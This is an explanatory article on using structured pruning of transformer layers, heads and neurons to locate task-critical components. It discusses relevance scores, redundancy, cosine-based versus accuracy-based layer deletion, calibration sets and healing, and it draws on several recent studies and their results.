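# Structured pruning as a way to locate task-critical components in language models

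## How removing parts of a model becomes a measurement

Structured pruning removes whole components, such as layers, attention heads or neurons, from a trained neural network. Engineers developed it to make models smaller and faster, but researchers now also use it to study how language models work. They remove a component, retest the model on a narrow task such as recalling facts or solving arithmetic problems, and use the change in accuracy to measure how much the task depends on that component. The task did not need the component if accuracy stays about the same, whereas a sharp drop means the removal damaged something the task depends on.

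*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to factual knowledge. If a model still answers common benchmark questions after losing a layer, the weights in that layer are not necessary for storing the knowledge behind the answers. A layer can hold a fact and still be unnecessary because another layer holds the same fact. It can also be necessary without holding any facts.

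### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector it receives and adds the update to that vector:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)

Here xₗ is the vector that enters layer l, and fₗ stands for everything the layer computes. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, it equals the token's starting vector plus all the layers' updates. The unembedding matrix then turns this final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the model's next token.

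A layer has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention part carries information from one token position to another through several parallel heads. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each head by four matrices. The query and key matrices control where the head takes information from. The query matrix multiplies the current token's vector, and the key matrix multiplies the vectors of that token and all earlier ones. Comparing the results gives each position a weight, and the weights sum to one. The value and output matrices control what the head passes on. The value matrix extracts content from each position, the head averages that content using the weights, and the output matrix converts the average into an update to the residual stream.

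The MLP works on each token separately. Early transformers used two matrices here. Most recent models, among them Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral, use a gated form with three, according to *Prox* (2026):

MLP(x) = (SiLU(x · W_gate) ⊙ (x · W_up)) · W_down

The gate and up matrices each expand the vector. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two expanded vectors, and the down matrix brings the product back to the original length. Each entry of the expanded vector is a neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the token vector has 4,096 entries and each MLP has 14,336 neurons, according to the matrix sizes listed in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025). A neuron therefore has one column in the gate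 matrix, one column in the up matrix and one row in the down matrix. The two columns determine how strongly the neuron responds to a token, and the row is the vector it adds to the residual stream, scaled by that response. Ferrando and colleagues compare this arrangement to a memory in which the columns detect patterns and the rows hold the matching content, which is one reason researchers look for facts in MLPs.

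*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that the residual stream is the only channel between layers and between token positions. Removing a component therefore takes one term out of the final sum and also changes the input to every later component. If an experimenter deletes layer 10, layer 11 receives the vector that used to enter layer 10. Gromov and colleagues expect this mismatch to be very damaging generally, unless neighbouring layers change the vector very little. A fall in accuracy can come from either the missing term or the changed inputs, so some experimenters follow the removal with healing, a short fine-tuning run that repairs the mismatch between the remaining parts.

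### Structured and unstructured pruning

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero without changing the network's shape. It often preserves performance better than structured pruning for the same fraction of weights removed, but the pruned network usually needs specialised hardware to run faster, as *Improving Generalization in LLM Structured Pruning via Function-Aware Neuron Grouping* (2025) explains. Structured pruning removes entire rows, columns or layers, which leaves smaller matrices that ordinary chips process faster.

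Structured pruning is useful for measurement because it removes whole units, such as layers or heads. Each unit has a definite input and output, so the effect of removing it can be traced to a specific part of the model. The effect of removing a million scattered weights can't be located this way, even if the model fails without them.

Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme (2026), in *Prune, Update and Trim*, divide structured methods by what they remove:

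- Depth pruning removes a whole layer, or only its attention part or only its MLP. The addition in the residual stream makes this easy: without the update, xₗ₊₁ simply equals xₗ.
- Width pruning removes rows and columns inside a layer. To remove one neuron, the experimenter deletes its gate column, its up column and its down row together, a grouping that *Multi-Objective Structured Pruning of LLMs for Latency and Model Size Optimization* (2026) spells out. In Llama 3.1 8B that comes to 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights.
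- Head pruning removes a block of columns from the query, key and value matrices and the matching rows from the output matrix.

In recent models such as Llama 3 and Qwen3, several query heads share one key head and one value head, which is called grouped-query attention. Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues remove a shared key-value head together with all the query heads that use it, so each cell on their maps represents a group of heads.

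Pruning is a permanent form of ablation, which means switching off or replacing a component to see what changes. Deleting a component has the same effect on the output as setting its contribution to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that an activation of zero has no special meaning, and they consider it slightly more principled to substitute the component's average activation. Suppose a head adds the same vector to the residual stream for every input. The head carries no information about the input, yet deleting it may disrupt every later layer that depends on that vector. Substituting the head's average output would do no harm, because the average is that same vector.

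### The procedure

An experiment starts with a task and a metric. Multiple-choice questions are common because they have a known chance level (0.25 for four options, 0.5 for yes-or-no questions). The experimenter measures the full model's accuracy and sets aside some examples as a calibration set for deciding what to remove. The final test uses other examples, since a set of components chosen for its score on particular questions will tend to score higher on those questions than on new ones.

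Next comes the scoring of the components. The direct way is to remove each one in turn, run the calibration set, put the component back and go on to the next. With 32 layers this takes 32 evaluations of the model. With hundreds of thousands of neurons it is rarely practical, and experimenters turn to estimates. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, use both routes. Their ablation score is the absolute change in the model's average loss, its prediction error, when a component goes. Where direct removal costs too much, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights once, and use it to estimate the effect of moving each component's weights to zero:

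estimated score = |Σ (∂L/∂θᵢ) · (−θᵢ)|

The sum runs over the weights θᵢ of one component, and L is the loss. The estimate treats the loss as linear between the current weights and zero, which is a strong assumption for a whole component. Because both scores are absolute values, a component whose removal improves the model can rank as high as one whose removal harms it.

In a single-removal experiment, the scores are the result, and the experimenter plots them as a sensitivity map, often a heat map with layers along one side and tasks along the other. To find out how much of the model a task does not need, the experimenter has to remove many components together. One-shot removal ranks the components once and deletes the lowest-scoring ones. Iterative removal deletes the lowest-scoring component, rescores the rest in the reduced model, and repeats. Removing eight of 32 layers iteratively requires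 32 + 31 + … + 25 = 228 evaluations, compared with 32 for one-shot removal.

The experimenter then tests the model at each stage and plots accuracy against the fraction removed. The curve often stays flat for a stretch and then falls steeply. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, Gromov and colleagues found that Llama 2 models kept most of their accuracy until 45% to 55% of the layers were gone, then dropped to the level of random guessing. The fraction at which the drop occurs is called the collapse point. It depends on the order of removal as well as the model, so a model that collapses late under one order may collapse early under another.

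### The relevance score

Raw drops in accuracy are hard to compare between tasks with different chance levels. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, proposed a score that corrects for this by measuring the share of above-chance accuracy that a removal destroys:

relevance = 1 − max(accuracy after removal − chance, 0) / max(full accuracy − chance, 0)

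If a model answers 85% of four-option questions correctly, but only 70% without layer 12, its accuracy above chance falls from 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60 to 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.75, so the relevance of layer 12 is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, meaning that the model lost a quarter of its above-chance accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, where chance is 0.50, the same fall would give a relevance of 1 − 0.20/0.35, or about 0.43, because less of the original accuracy was above chance.

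A score of 0 means no change, and a score of 1 means accuracy fell to chance or below. Sometimes the model improves without the component, which gives a negative score. If the full model is no better than guessing, the denominator is zero and the score has no meaning. The score is also unreliable when the full model is only slightly better than guessing. For example, if full accuracy is 0.30 on four-option questions, where chance is 0.25, one percentage point of noise shifts the score by 0.2.

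The number of questions matters for the same reason. With 500 questions, the measured accuracy of 0.70 in the example has a standard error of about 0.02, which puts the relevance of layer 12 at roughly 0.25 ± 0.07, even if the full model's accuracy is exact. Hinostroza and colleagues found that their maps of Llama 3 8B began to settle at about 500 examples. These maps showed the same sets of relevant and irrelevant layers as maps made with 3,000 examples, though some differences were visible. Small differences in shade on a map made with fewer than 500 examples deserve little weight.

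### Why a map does not read off storage

A model with all its layers intact might answer four-option questions about capital cities with an accuracy of 0.85. If layers 5 and 9 each hold a complete table of capitals, and either layer is enough to produce the right answer, the model still scores 0.85 when only one of them is removed. Each layer therefore has a relevance of 0, even though these are the only two layers that hold the knowledge. Removing both lowers accuracy to 0.25, which gives the pair a relevance of 1.

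Now suppose that only layer 5 holds the table, and it adds the capital to the residual stream in a form the unembedding matrix cannot use. Layer 9 converts whatever layer 5 supplies into a usable form. Removing either layer reduces accuracy to chance, so both have a relevance of 1, and the map doesn't show which one holds the table. In a third arrangement, each layer contributes part of the evidence, so removing either one lowers accuracy only partway.

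| Arrangement | Relevance of layer 5 | Relevance of layer 9 | Relevance of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant: either layer is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Serial: layer 9 needs layer 5's output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Additive: each supplies part | for example 0.5 | for example 0.5 | 1 |

Relevance scores are therefore not shares of a fixed total. They sum to 0 in the first row and 2 in the second, though the model names the same capitals correctly in both.

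The redundant case is an old puzzle in the philosophy of causation. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates it with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Mueller concludes that only a test of all combinations is sure to find every cause, and that such a test would take too much computation in a large network. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers and more than ten million sets of eight.

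It is less clear how often real models contain true redundancy. Mueller wrote in 2024 that researchers had not yet documented simultaneous, fully redundant causes in large language models, and expected that contributions would often add up, so that removing any one of them would have a visible effect. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, have since looked for serial (AND), redundant (OR) and additive (ADDER) arrangements in GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied model. The model's task was to end a sentence with the right name. If Mary and John visit a store and John then gives someone a drink, for example, the sentence should end with "Mary". They sorted the connections between components into the three groups, then removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how far the output distribution moved. Removing two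 connections did about as much damage as removing one in the serial groups, and much more in the additive groups. In the redundant groups, removing a single connection had little effect, but this result is partly built in, since Chen and colleagues had used single replacements to sort the connections. They also found that redundant connections almost always came from components with the same function, while serial ones typically joined different functions. This fits the idea that redundant components are spare copies and serial ones are successive steps.

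Iterative removal catches some redundancy that one-shot removal misses. In the redundant toy model, layers 5 and 9 both score 0, so a one-shot ranking puts both near the top of the deletion list, and the model fails the task once both are gone. An iterative procedure deletes layer 5 and scores the model again. Layer 9 now has a relevance of 1, so it is kept. Hinostroza and colleagues compared the two procedures on Mistral 7B with a set of mathematics problems, removing a quarter of the layers with each. Accuracy was 0.22 after one-shot removal and 0.44 after iterative removal. Redundancy could explain such a gap, but so could other changes in how the remaining layers interact. Iterative removal is still greedy, since it never reverses an earlier deletion, and it may miss a better set of layers to remove.

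A related difficulty is self-repair, in which later components change their output to compensate for a removed one. This can make an active component look less important than it is.

### Localised and distributed knowledge as testable claims

The terms "localised" and "distributed" are of little use in an experiment unless they predict different results. Knowledge is localised if its use depends on a small set of components that contribute little to other tasks. Removing that set should bring the task's relevance score close to 1 while the scores for other tasks stay close to 0. Knowledge is distributed if it is spread over many components that also serve other tasks. In that case no such set exists, and any removal large enough to destroy performance on the task also damages other abilities.

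Michaud and colleagues point out that if each skill had its own neurons, turning a general model into a narrow one would only require deleting the neurons for the unwanted skills. To test whether skills are separated this way, they prune a network as far as possible while preserving its performance on one task, then check whether it can still perform a second task.

Both definitions concern sets of components, so a map made by removing one component at a time cannot show which applies. The redundant toy model's knowledge is localised in two layers, provided that the model can perform other tasks without them. Yet its map is blank, as we would expect if the knowledge were spread thinly over the whole network. A blank map shows only that no single component is indispensable to the task.

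### Necessity, sufficiency and the specificity control

A set of components is necessary for a task if the model can't perform the task without it, and sufficient if the model can still perform the task when everything else is removed. In the redundant toy model, either layer is sufficient, given the rest of the network, so neither is necessary. In the serial model, the task requires both layers, so each is necessary but not sufficient. Chen and colleagues apply corresponding standards to a circuit, a set of components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's output on its own, and complete if the model can no longer perform the task when the circuit is removed.

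A high relevance score is evidence that a component is necessary for the task, while the flat part of a collapse curve is evidence that the remaining layers are sufficient for it. The flat part is poor evidence that the removed layers held nothing relevant, because they may have duplicated what the remaining layers do.

A component can be necessary or sufficient for a task without storing the information the task requires. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Disabling either one breaks the completion, so both are necessary, though only the neuron links the phrase to its ending. A sufficiency test does distinguish them. If the experimenter runs the model on random words and inserts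 the neuron's output from the original run, the model produces "Prize" again, while inserting the head's output alone has no effect. But a component can pass this test without storing the answer, because its output already reflects the computation before it. In the serial toy model, inserting layer 9's output would restore the right capital even though layer 9 stores no capitals.

Removing a component also disables everything it does, including work unrelated to the knowledge being studied. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in" involves the language of the sentence, the identity of the landmark and the fact that the sentence is about a location, and that ablating a component affects the model if it matters for any of these. A layer that helps the model understand English will be highly relevant to nearly everything, including questions about capitals.

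A pruning experiment needs a specificity control, which compares the damage to the target task with the damage that the same removal does to unrelated tasks. Hinostroza and colleagues report that removing layer 14 from OLMo, an open research model, cut accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems and by about 1% on a set of programming instructions. The comparison works best when the tasks share a format. If the target task uses lettered options and the control task does not, a layer that only handles the letters will appear to store knowledge.

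The other quantity is the damage from removing a random set of components of the same size. Removing a large part of any network does harm, so the choice of components is informative only if its effect differs from that of a random choice. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers and then healed the model, random choices preserved a task about as well as choices based on relevance. When they removed half the layers, the relevance-based choice scored 42.2 and the random one 20.5, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is a perfect score. Random sets also need to be comparable in depth. The first two layers and the last two matter for almost any task, so a random set that includes them makes the chosen set look harmless by comparison.

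A removal that passes both controls is good evidence that the use of some knowledge is localised, but it doesn't rule out the serial case, in which the knowledge is stored in an earlier layer. If layer 5 holds the table of capitals and layer 9 only converts their names, removing layer 9 will make the model fail on capitals, do far more damage than a random removal and spare every other task, even though the table is intact.

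## Deleting whole layers to find where factual knowledge sits

To learn how a language model's weights store knowledge, Gromov and colleagues deleted larger and larger blocks of layers from seven open models and tested whether the models could still answer exam questions. The models came from the Llama 2, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families and had between 32 and 80 layers.

### Choosing layers by how little they change the vector

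Gromov and colleagues expected models to keep working after losing some layers because the residual stream ends as the sum of the starting vector and every layer's update. Losing a few terms would hardly change a sum of many independent terms, but each layer computes its update from the vector that earlier layers have built. Deleting a layer or a block of layers should therefore do little harm only if the layer or block barely changes that vector. They also predicted that deleting early layers would do more damage than deleting late ones, because more layers would then have to work from an altered input.

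To measure how much a block of n layers changes the vector, they used the angular distance between the vector entering the block and the vector leaving it:

d(xₗ, xₗ₊ₙ) = (1/π) · arccos( xₗ · xₗ₊ₙ / (‖xₗ‖ ‖xₗ₊ₙ‖) )

The fraction inside the brackets is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way (cosine similarity 1), 0.5 when they are at right angles (cosine similarity 0) and 1 when they point in opposite directions (cosine similarity −1). A cosine similarity of 0.95 gives a distance of about 0.10. They took the vectors at the last token of each text, the only token whose vector depends on the whole text, and averaged the distance over many texts.

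To delete eight layers from a 32-layer model, the experimenter compares the vector entering layer 1 with the one entering layer 9, then layer 2 with layer 10, and so on through all 25 possible blocks, and deletes the block with the smallest distance. This is fast because it needs only ordinary runs of the intact model. When Hinostroza and colleagues timed the deletion of a quarter of Llama 3 8B, a cosine-based choice took about nine minutes on average, while a choice based on measured accuracy took 4.6 hours. However, the distance is only a prediction of the damage, since it is calculated before any layers are removed.

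After deleting layers, Gromov and colleagues "healed" each shortened model by training it for 5,000 steps on C4, a large collection of web text. They kept the remaining weights fixed and trained only small matrices added to the MLPs. C4 contains ordinary prose, so healing gave the models no practice on the exam.

### Exam scores collapse while the loss on ordinary text rises smoothly

In most of the models, the distances were smallest among the deeper layers, except that blocks that included the last layer had the largest or nearly the largest distances. The rule therefore mostly deleted deep layers and kept the last one.

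Gromov and colleagues found that MMLU accuracy stayed flat as they deleted layers, then dropped suddenly. The drop came at 45% to 55% of the layers for the Llama 2 models, 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models. Healing raised accuracy a little and slightly delayed the collapse. The larger Llama 2 models tolerated deletion better, perhaps because a deeper model has more layers to spare, or because the smaller models had received more training for their size and had fewer redundant weights. Unlike the other models, Qwen had some early blocks with small distances, which Gromov and colleagues suspect explain its early collapse.

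Before healing, the models' loss on held-out C4 text jumped at roughly the fraction of removed layers where the exam scores fell sharply. After healing, it rose slowly and steadily, even past the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. In Llama 2 70B, this continued until at least 80% of the layers were gone. So a healed model could predict ordinary text fairly well while scoring near chance on MMLU.

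The smooth loss is a reason not to treat the collapse point as the depth at which the knowledge sits. Accuracy counts only whether the right option comes first, so a gradual weakening of the right answer can produce a sudden drop. The loss can also mislead, because it averages over all tokens. Most of them require no obscure facts, so a small rise could hide a large decline in factual recall.

### Two explanations for the unnecessary layers

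Gromov and colleagues offer two explanations for the flat stretch. Current training methods may not make good use of the parameters in the deeper layers, or the shallow layers may play a critical role in storing knowledge. These could both be true, but only the second is about where facts are stored.

The first explanation has some independent support. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes research that links the weak contribution of deep layers to the design of most current models. The variance of the residual stream grows rapidly with depth, and deep layers pass on their input almost unchanged. On this account, the deep layers are dispensable for a reason unrelated to factual knowledge.

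To probe the second explanation, Gromov and colleagues looked for tasks that depend on deep layers. They tested the shortened Llama 2 70B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene. Scores on both fell as soon as they deleted any layers. Small errors building up over a long answer did not seem to explain this. When the model had to write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, its accuracy still stayed flat over a range of deletions, though it started at about 43% instead of 69%. They took these results as initial evidence that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for knowledge.

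In Llama 2 7B, deleting random or shallow layers lowered MMLU scores clearly more than deleting the layers chosen by angular distance. We would expect this if the shallow layers held the facts, but the residual-stream argument predicts it wherever the facts are, because deleting an early layer disturbs every layer after it. A simpler method deletes the deepest layers except the last, without measuring anything. On Llama 2 70B, it did badly without healing but nearly matched the distance-based choice with healing. Gromov and colleagues concluded that healing repairs the join between the remaining layers and does not teach the model new knowledge. The result also means that small differences in angular distance among the deep layers are a poor guide to which of them a healed model needs.

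Deleting a layer is also a coarse test, because it removes an attention part and an MLP together. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) cites earlier results in which Mistral's MMLU accuracy fell from over 0.6 to under 0.3 after the removal of four MLPs, but stayed above 0.6 after the removal of 12 attention parts. This fits the view that models store facts in MLPs. However, the four-MLP result is hard to reconcile with Mistral 7B's collapse point of 35%, since 35% of its 32 layers is about 11 layers, and therefore 11 MLPs. The experiments may have removed different MLPs, or an attention part may do harm when it stays in place without the MLP that normally follows it. Deleting whole layers cannot distinguish between these explanations.

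### How a layer can change little and still be essential

Angular distance is based on the assumption that a layer that barely changes its input has little effect on the output. Hinostroza and colleagues tested this assumption with a theorem and then with measurements. Their cosine score for a layer is 1 minus the cosine similarity between its input and output, averaged over all tokens. It depends on the same angle as the angular distance, so a layer that barely changes the vector's direction scores low on both.

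The theorem concerns any set of distinct inputs with labels and any positive number ε, however small. It states that someone can build a transformer with these properties:

- The model labels every input correctly.
- One layer has a cosine score of exactly ε, the lowest in the model.
- Deleting that layer reduces accuracy to zero.

A three-layer example shows how this is possible. The vector has three entries. The first is the score for the right answer, the second is the score for a wrong answer, and the unembedding matrix ignores the third. Layer 1 adds 100 to the third entry. Layer 2 adds 1 to the first. Layer 3 adds 100 times the first entry to that entry and subtracts 100 from the third.

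| Stage | Full model | Layer 2 deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| After layer 1 | (0, 1, 100) | (0, 1, 100) |
| After layer 2 | (1, 1, 100) | not present |
| After layer 3 | (101, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |

The full model ranks the right answer ahead, 101 to 1. Without layer 2, layer 3 has nothing to amplify, and the wrong answer wins 1 to 0. Yet layer 2's cosine score is only about 0.00005, because adding 1 to a vector of length 100 barely changes its direction. Layers 1 and 3 both score about 0.99, mostly because they change a number that has no effect on the answer. Replacing 100 with larger numbers can bring layer 2's score as close to zero as we like.

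The construction needs both large changes in directions the task ignores and a later layer that amplifies a small signal. Hinostroza and colleagues think both arise naturally in trained models, since much of what a model computes will be irrelevant to any one task. A theorem about hand-built networks can't show how often this happens in trained ones.

### Cosine scores and measured damage in trained models

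In OLMo, layer 16 has a very low cosine score, so a pruning rule based on cosine similarity would delete it early. But when Hinostroza and colleagues removed the layer, accuracy fell by an average of 66% across ten datasets, and it fell to chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions.

To see how typical this is, they removed the 28 middle layers of OLMo, Mistral and Pythia (another open research model) one at a time and compared each layer's cosine score with the resulting change in accuracy. They left out the first two and last two layers, which both methods easily identify as important. The correlation was −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo. A negative correlation is expected because removing layers that change their input more should reduce accuracy more. Squaring the correlations shows that a linear relation with the cosine score accounts for about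 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in damage, respectively.

They also report that cosine similarity gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This figure is less informative than it looks, because with 28 layers a random ranking would be wrong 96.4% of the time, and a ranking that was off by one place everywhere would be wrong in every case. Their rate of substantial errors, 53.6%, is more useful.

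Some of the disagreement between the cosine scores and accuracy may come from how each was measured. For four of the datasets, the cosine scores came from long sequences made by joining many examples, but accuracy came from single examples. For the multiple-choice tests, the two measures used differently worded prompts. Accuracy also carries sampling noise, which weakens any correlation. These factors are unlikely to explain a disagreement as large as the one at OLMo's layer 16.

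The accuracy maps vary widely between datasets, while the cosine maps look much the same for all of them. The similarity of the cosine maps had led earlier researchers to conclude that a layer's importance hardly depends on the task. But OLMo's layer 14 matters for mathematics and hardly for code, and removing Mistral's layer 23 even raised accuracy on the mathematics problems by about 25%, while lowering it on the programming instructions by about 6%. A cosine map would not show such differences if the layer turned the vector by a similar angle on both kinds of text.

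Cosine similarity also ignores changes in vector length, so a layer that doubled the length of every vector without turning it would get a score of zero. In *SimDiff*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest that this may help explain why cosine-based deletion works much better on some models than on others. They used this method to remove single layers from three models and measured how well the models still predicted Wikipedia text. Llama 2 7B declined fairly gradually, while Mistral 7B v0.3 and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed abruptly after a certain number of deletions. The Llama 2 family, which had the latest collapse points in the original experiment, may be an unusually favourable case for the method.

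### The two rankings on MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K

Hinostroza and colleagues then repeated the comparison between knowledge and reasoning. They applied the original block-deletion rule to one copy of the model, and from another they repeatedly deleted the layer with the lowest relevance score, using training questions from the task being tested. Their model was Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, while Gromov and colleagues had used Llama 2 70B, which has 80, so deleting one layer removes about 3% of the smaller model and just over 1% of the larger.

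Under the original rule, Llama 3 8B behaved much like Llama 2 70B. MMLU accuracy held steady at first, while HellaSwag and especially GSM8K declined. When accuracy guided the deletions, HellaSwag accuracy remained above 75% with 22% of the layers gone, and GSM8K barely declined over the first two deletions. The immediate harm to reasoning had come partly from deleting the wrong layers and partly from deleting them as one block. When Hinostroza and colleagues kept the cosine score but removed layers one at a time, HellaSwag accuracy fell less abruptly.

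Their pruning experiments on the same model give a cleaner comparison, because they recalculated both measures after every deletion. These are the accuracies without healing:

| Test (chance level) | Full model | 25% removed, by cosine | 25% removed, by accuracy | 50% removed, by cosine | 50% removed, by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (25) | 65.1 | 44.1 | 63.0 | 23.0 | 55.6 |
| HellaSwag (25) | 78.9 | 69.5 | 71.5 | 26.6 | 48.7 |
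| ARC-Easy (25) | 81.0 | 67.8 | 75.0 | 27.8 | 41.0 |
| BoolQ (50) | 82.0 | 66.3 | 84.0 | 42.7 | 79.6 |

Deleting half the model's layers reduces its MMLU accuracy to chance under one ranking, but under the other the model keeps about three quarters of its above-chance accuracy. The point at which MMLU accuracy collapses is therefore only a lower bound on how many layers the model can lose, since a better choice of layers to delete may always exist.

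The contrast that Gromov and colleagues drew between MMLU and HellaSwag still appears, but it is weaker. When half the layers were removed, with accuracy guiding the deletions, the model lost about 24% of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU and 56% on HellaSwag. It lost 72% on ARC-Easy, even though many of that test's school science questions call for facts. The loss was only 8% on BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage supplied to the model. A simple split, with facts in shallow layers and reasoning in deep ones, would not predict this order.

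There is better evidence that long chains of reasoning are fragile. When Wang and colleagues deleted layers from Qwen3 8B using a cosine-based rule, MMLU accuracy fell gradually, but accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, was close to zero once 10% of the layers were gone. A poor choice of layers cannot fully explain this. They also removed each layer of a smaller reasoning model, s1.1-7B, one at a time, and almost every removal lowered the AIME score. The competition has only 30 problems, so the scores for individual layers are imprecise.

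### Deleting layers one by one or all at once

One-shot removal relies on a map of the intact model. For the mathematics problems, Hinostroza and colleagues used such a map to choose layers 16, 19, 21, 23, 26, 27, 28 and 29 of Mistral 7B for deletion. All eight are in the second half of the model, which agrees with the general finding that deep layers are easier to remove. Deleting them all together still gave only half the accuracy of the iterative procedure.

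The relevance map changed with each deletion. Several layers had negative scores at the start, meaning that the model did better without them. Their scores became neutral or positive once layer 23 was removed, so the apparent harm had come from their combination with that layer. Layer 17 was moderately relevant at first and became highly relevant after later layers were removed. A layer's relevance therefore depends on which other layers are in the network. The cosine map changed much less, and only for layers after the deleted one. This stability follows from how the score works, since a layer's input cannot depend on later layers, so it does not show that the score measures a fixed property of the model.

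How much iterative removal helps depends on the task. With a quarter of the layers removed from Llama 3 8B, it beat one-shot removal by 84.0 to 52.2 on BoolQ and by 63.0 to 53.2 on MMLU, but one-shot removal was slightly better on HellaSwag, at 74.5 against 71.5. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven search methods and found little benefit from those that need more computation. With seven layers removed from Llama 3 8B, average accuracy on six commonsense and reading tests was 58.0 for one-shot removal, 60.7 for iterative removal and 60.1 for the slowest search.

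Methods with similar scores did not always delete the same layers. Kim and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of deleted layers as the number of shared layers divided by the number that appear in either set. When the goal was to preserve the prediction of web text, the average overlap was 0.63 for the Llama models but 0.36 for Qwen3 8B. When each method deleted seven layers from Qwen3 8B, 19 different layers appeared on at least one method's list, and none appeared on all seven methods' lists. One method did much worse than the others on this model, which lowers the agreement, but there was clearly no single set of seven unnecessary layers.

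### How the map depends on the calibration set

A relevance map needs a calibration set, and the choice of set has a large effect. Hinostroza and colleagues made several shortened versions of Llama 3 8B, each with a quarter of the model deleted. They used a different dataset to choose the layers to delete for each version, then tested every version on every task. One of the datasets, PIQA, consists of questions about everyday physical tasks.

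| Calibration set | MMLU | BoolQ | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 65.1 | 82.0 | 78.9 | 81.0 |
| MMLU | 63.0 | 75.3 | 63.1 | 62.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 44.8 | 66.9 | 73.6 | 75.0 |
| PIQA | 27.8 | 48.6 | 68.5 | 70.2 |
| C4 | 28.5 | 53.4 | 60.2 | 56.5 |

Removing eight layers barely lowers the model's MMLU accuracy when the layers are chosen using MMLU questions, but it eliminates nearly all of the model's above-chance accuracy on MMLU when they are chosen using PIQA questions. An experimenter who saw only the PIQA-guided result might conclude that those eight layers hold the model's factual knowledge. The removal even seems to pass a specificity control, since it destroys about 93% of the above-chance accuracy on MMLU but only about 19% on HellaSwag and on ARC-Easy.

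That conclusion would be hard to defend, because the model can still answer most of the questions in ARC-Easy, which also tests facts. Accuracy falls to chance on BoolQ as well as MMLU, even though BoolQ supplies the relevant passage. The removal therefore damaged something other than a general store of facts. MMLU and BoolQ were the two tests for which no other dataset gave a good choice of layers. Hinostroza and colleagues suggest that the other datasets do not cover MMLU's range of subjects, and they suspect that BoolQ differs because of its yes-or-no format. One control task in a different subject may therefore not be enough, and an experimenter needs several tasks that require facts and several that don't.

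Mixing the calibration data helped. Using 10% of the training questions from each of eight benchmarks produced a single shortened model with an average score of 65.0, compared with 70.0 for the full model and 60.1 for a model shortened by cosine similarity. Choosing layers with C4 alone gave 50.2. Cosine-based deletion scored about 60 whatever the calibration set, so it is the safer choice when an engineer has no suitable questions. That stability is less useful for locating knowledge, because cosine similarity hardly responds to the task.

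Experiments by Kim and colleagues support the same conclusion. They chose which layers to remove using either the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on the C4 dataset or how strongly it preferred right answers on commonsense questions. Perplexity mostly selected neighbouring layers in the middle and later parts of the models, while the commonsense criterion selected more scattered ones. In Qwen3 8B, removing nine layers chosen by perplexity all at once raised the average perplexity on three collections of text from 15.6 to 32.4. Removing nine layers chosen by the commonsense criterion raised it to about 54,000, so the model had nearly lost the ability to predict text. Yet the two shortened models scored almost the same on the commonsense and reading tests, 54.7 and 53.3, compared with 74.1 for the full model.

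Kim and colleagues conclude that whether a layer is redundant depends on what the experimenter asks the model to preserve. They changed the criterion and the data together, so they cannot tell which was responsible. They also used only 64 calibration examples and a single random seed. Even so, the Qwen3 result is large enough to show that a layer that is unnecessary for choosing between answers can be indispensable for producing ordinary text.

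### What healing does to a map

Healing can remove most of the differences between good and bad choices of layers. Hinostroza and colleagues deleted a quarter of Llama 3 8B by accuracy, by cosine similarity or at random, then fine-tuned each shortened model. On an average over eight tasks, scaled so that 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the accuracy-based choice scored 60.5 and the cosine-based choice 59.6. They describe random deletion as competitive, too. The separate tasks show where that is true:

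| Layers chosen by | MMLU before healing | MMLU after | BoolQ before healing | BoolQ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.0 | 61.6 | 84.0 | 89.3 |
| Cosine similarity | 44.1 | 58.8 | 66.3 | 89.0 |
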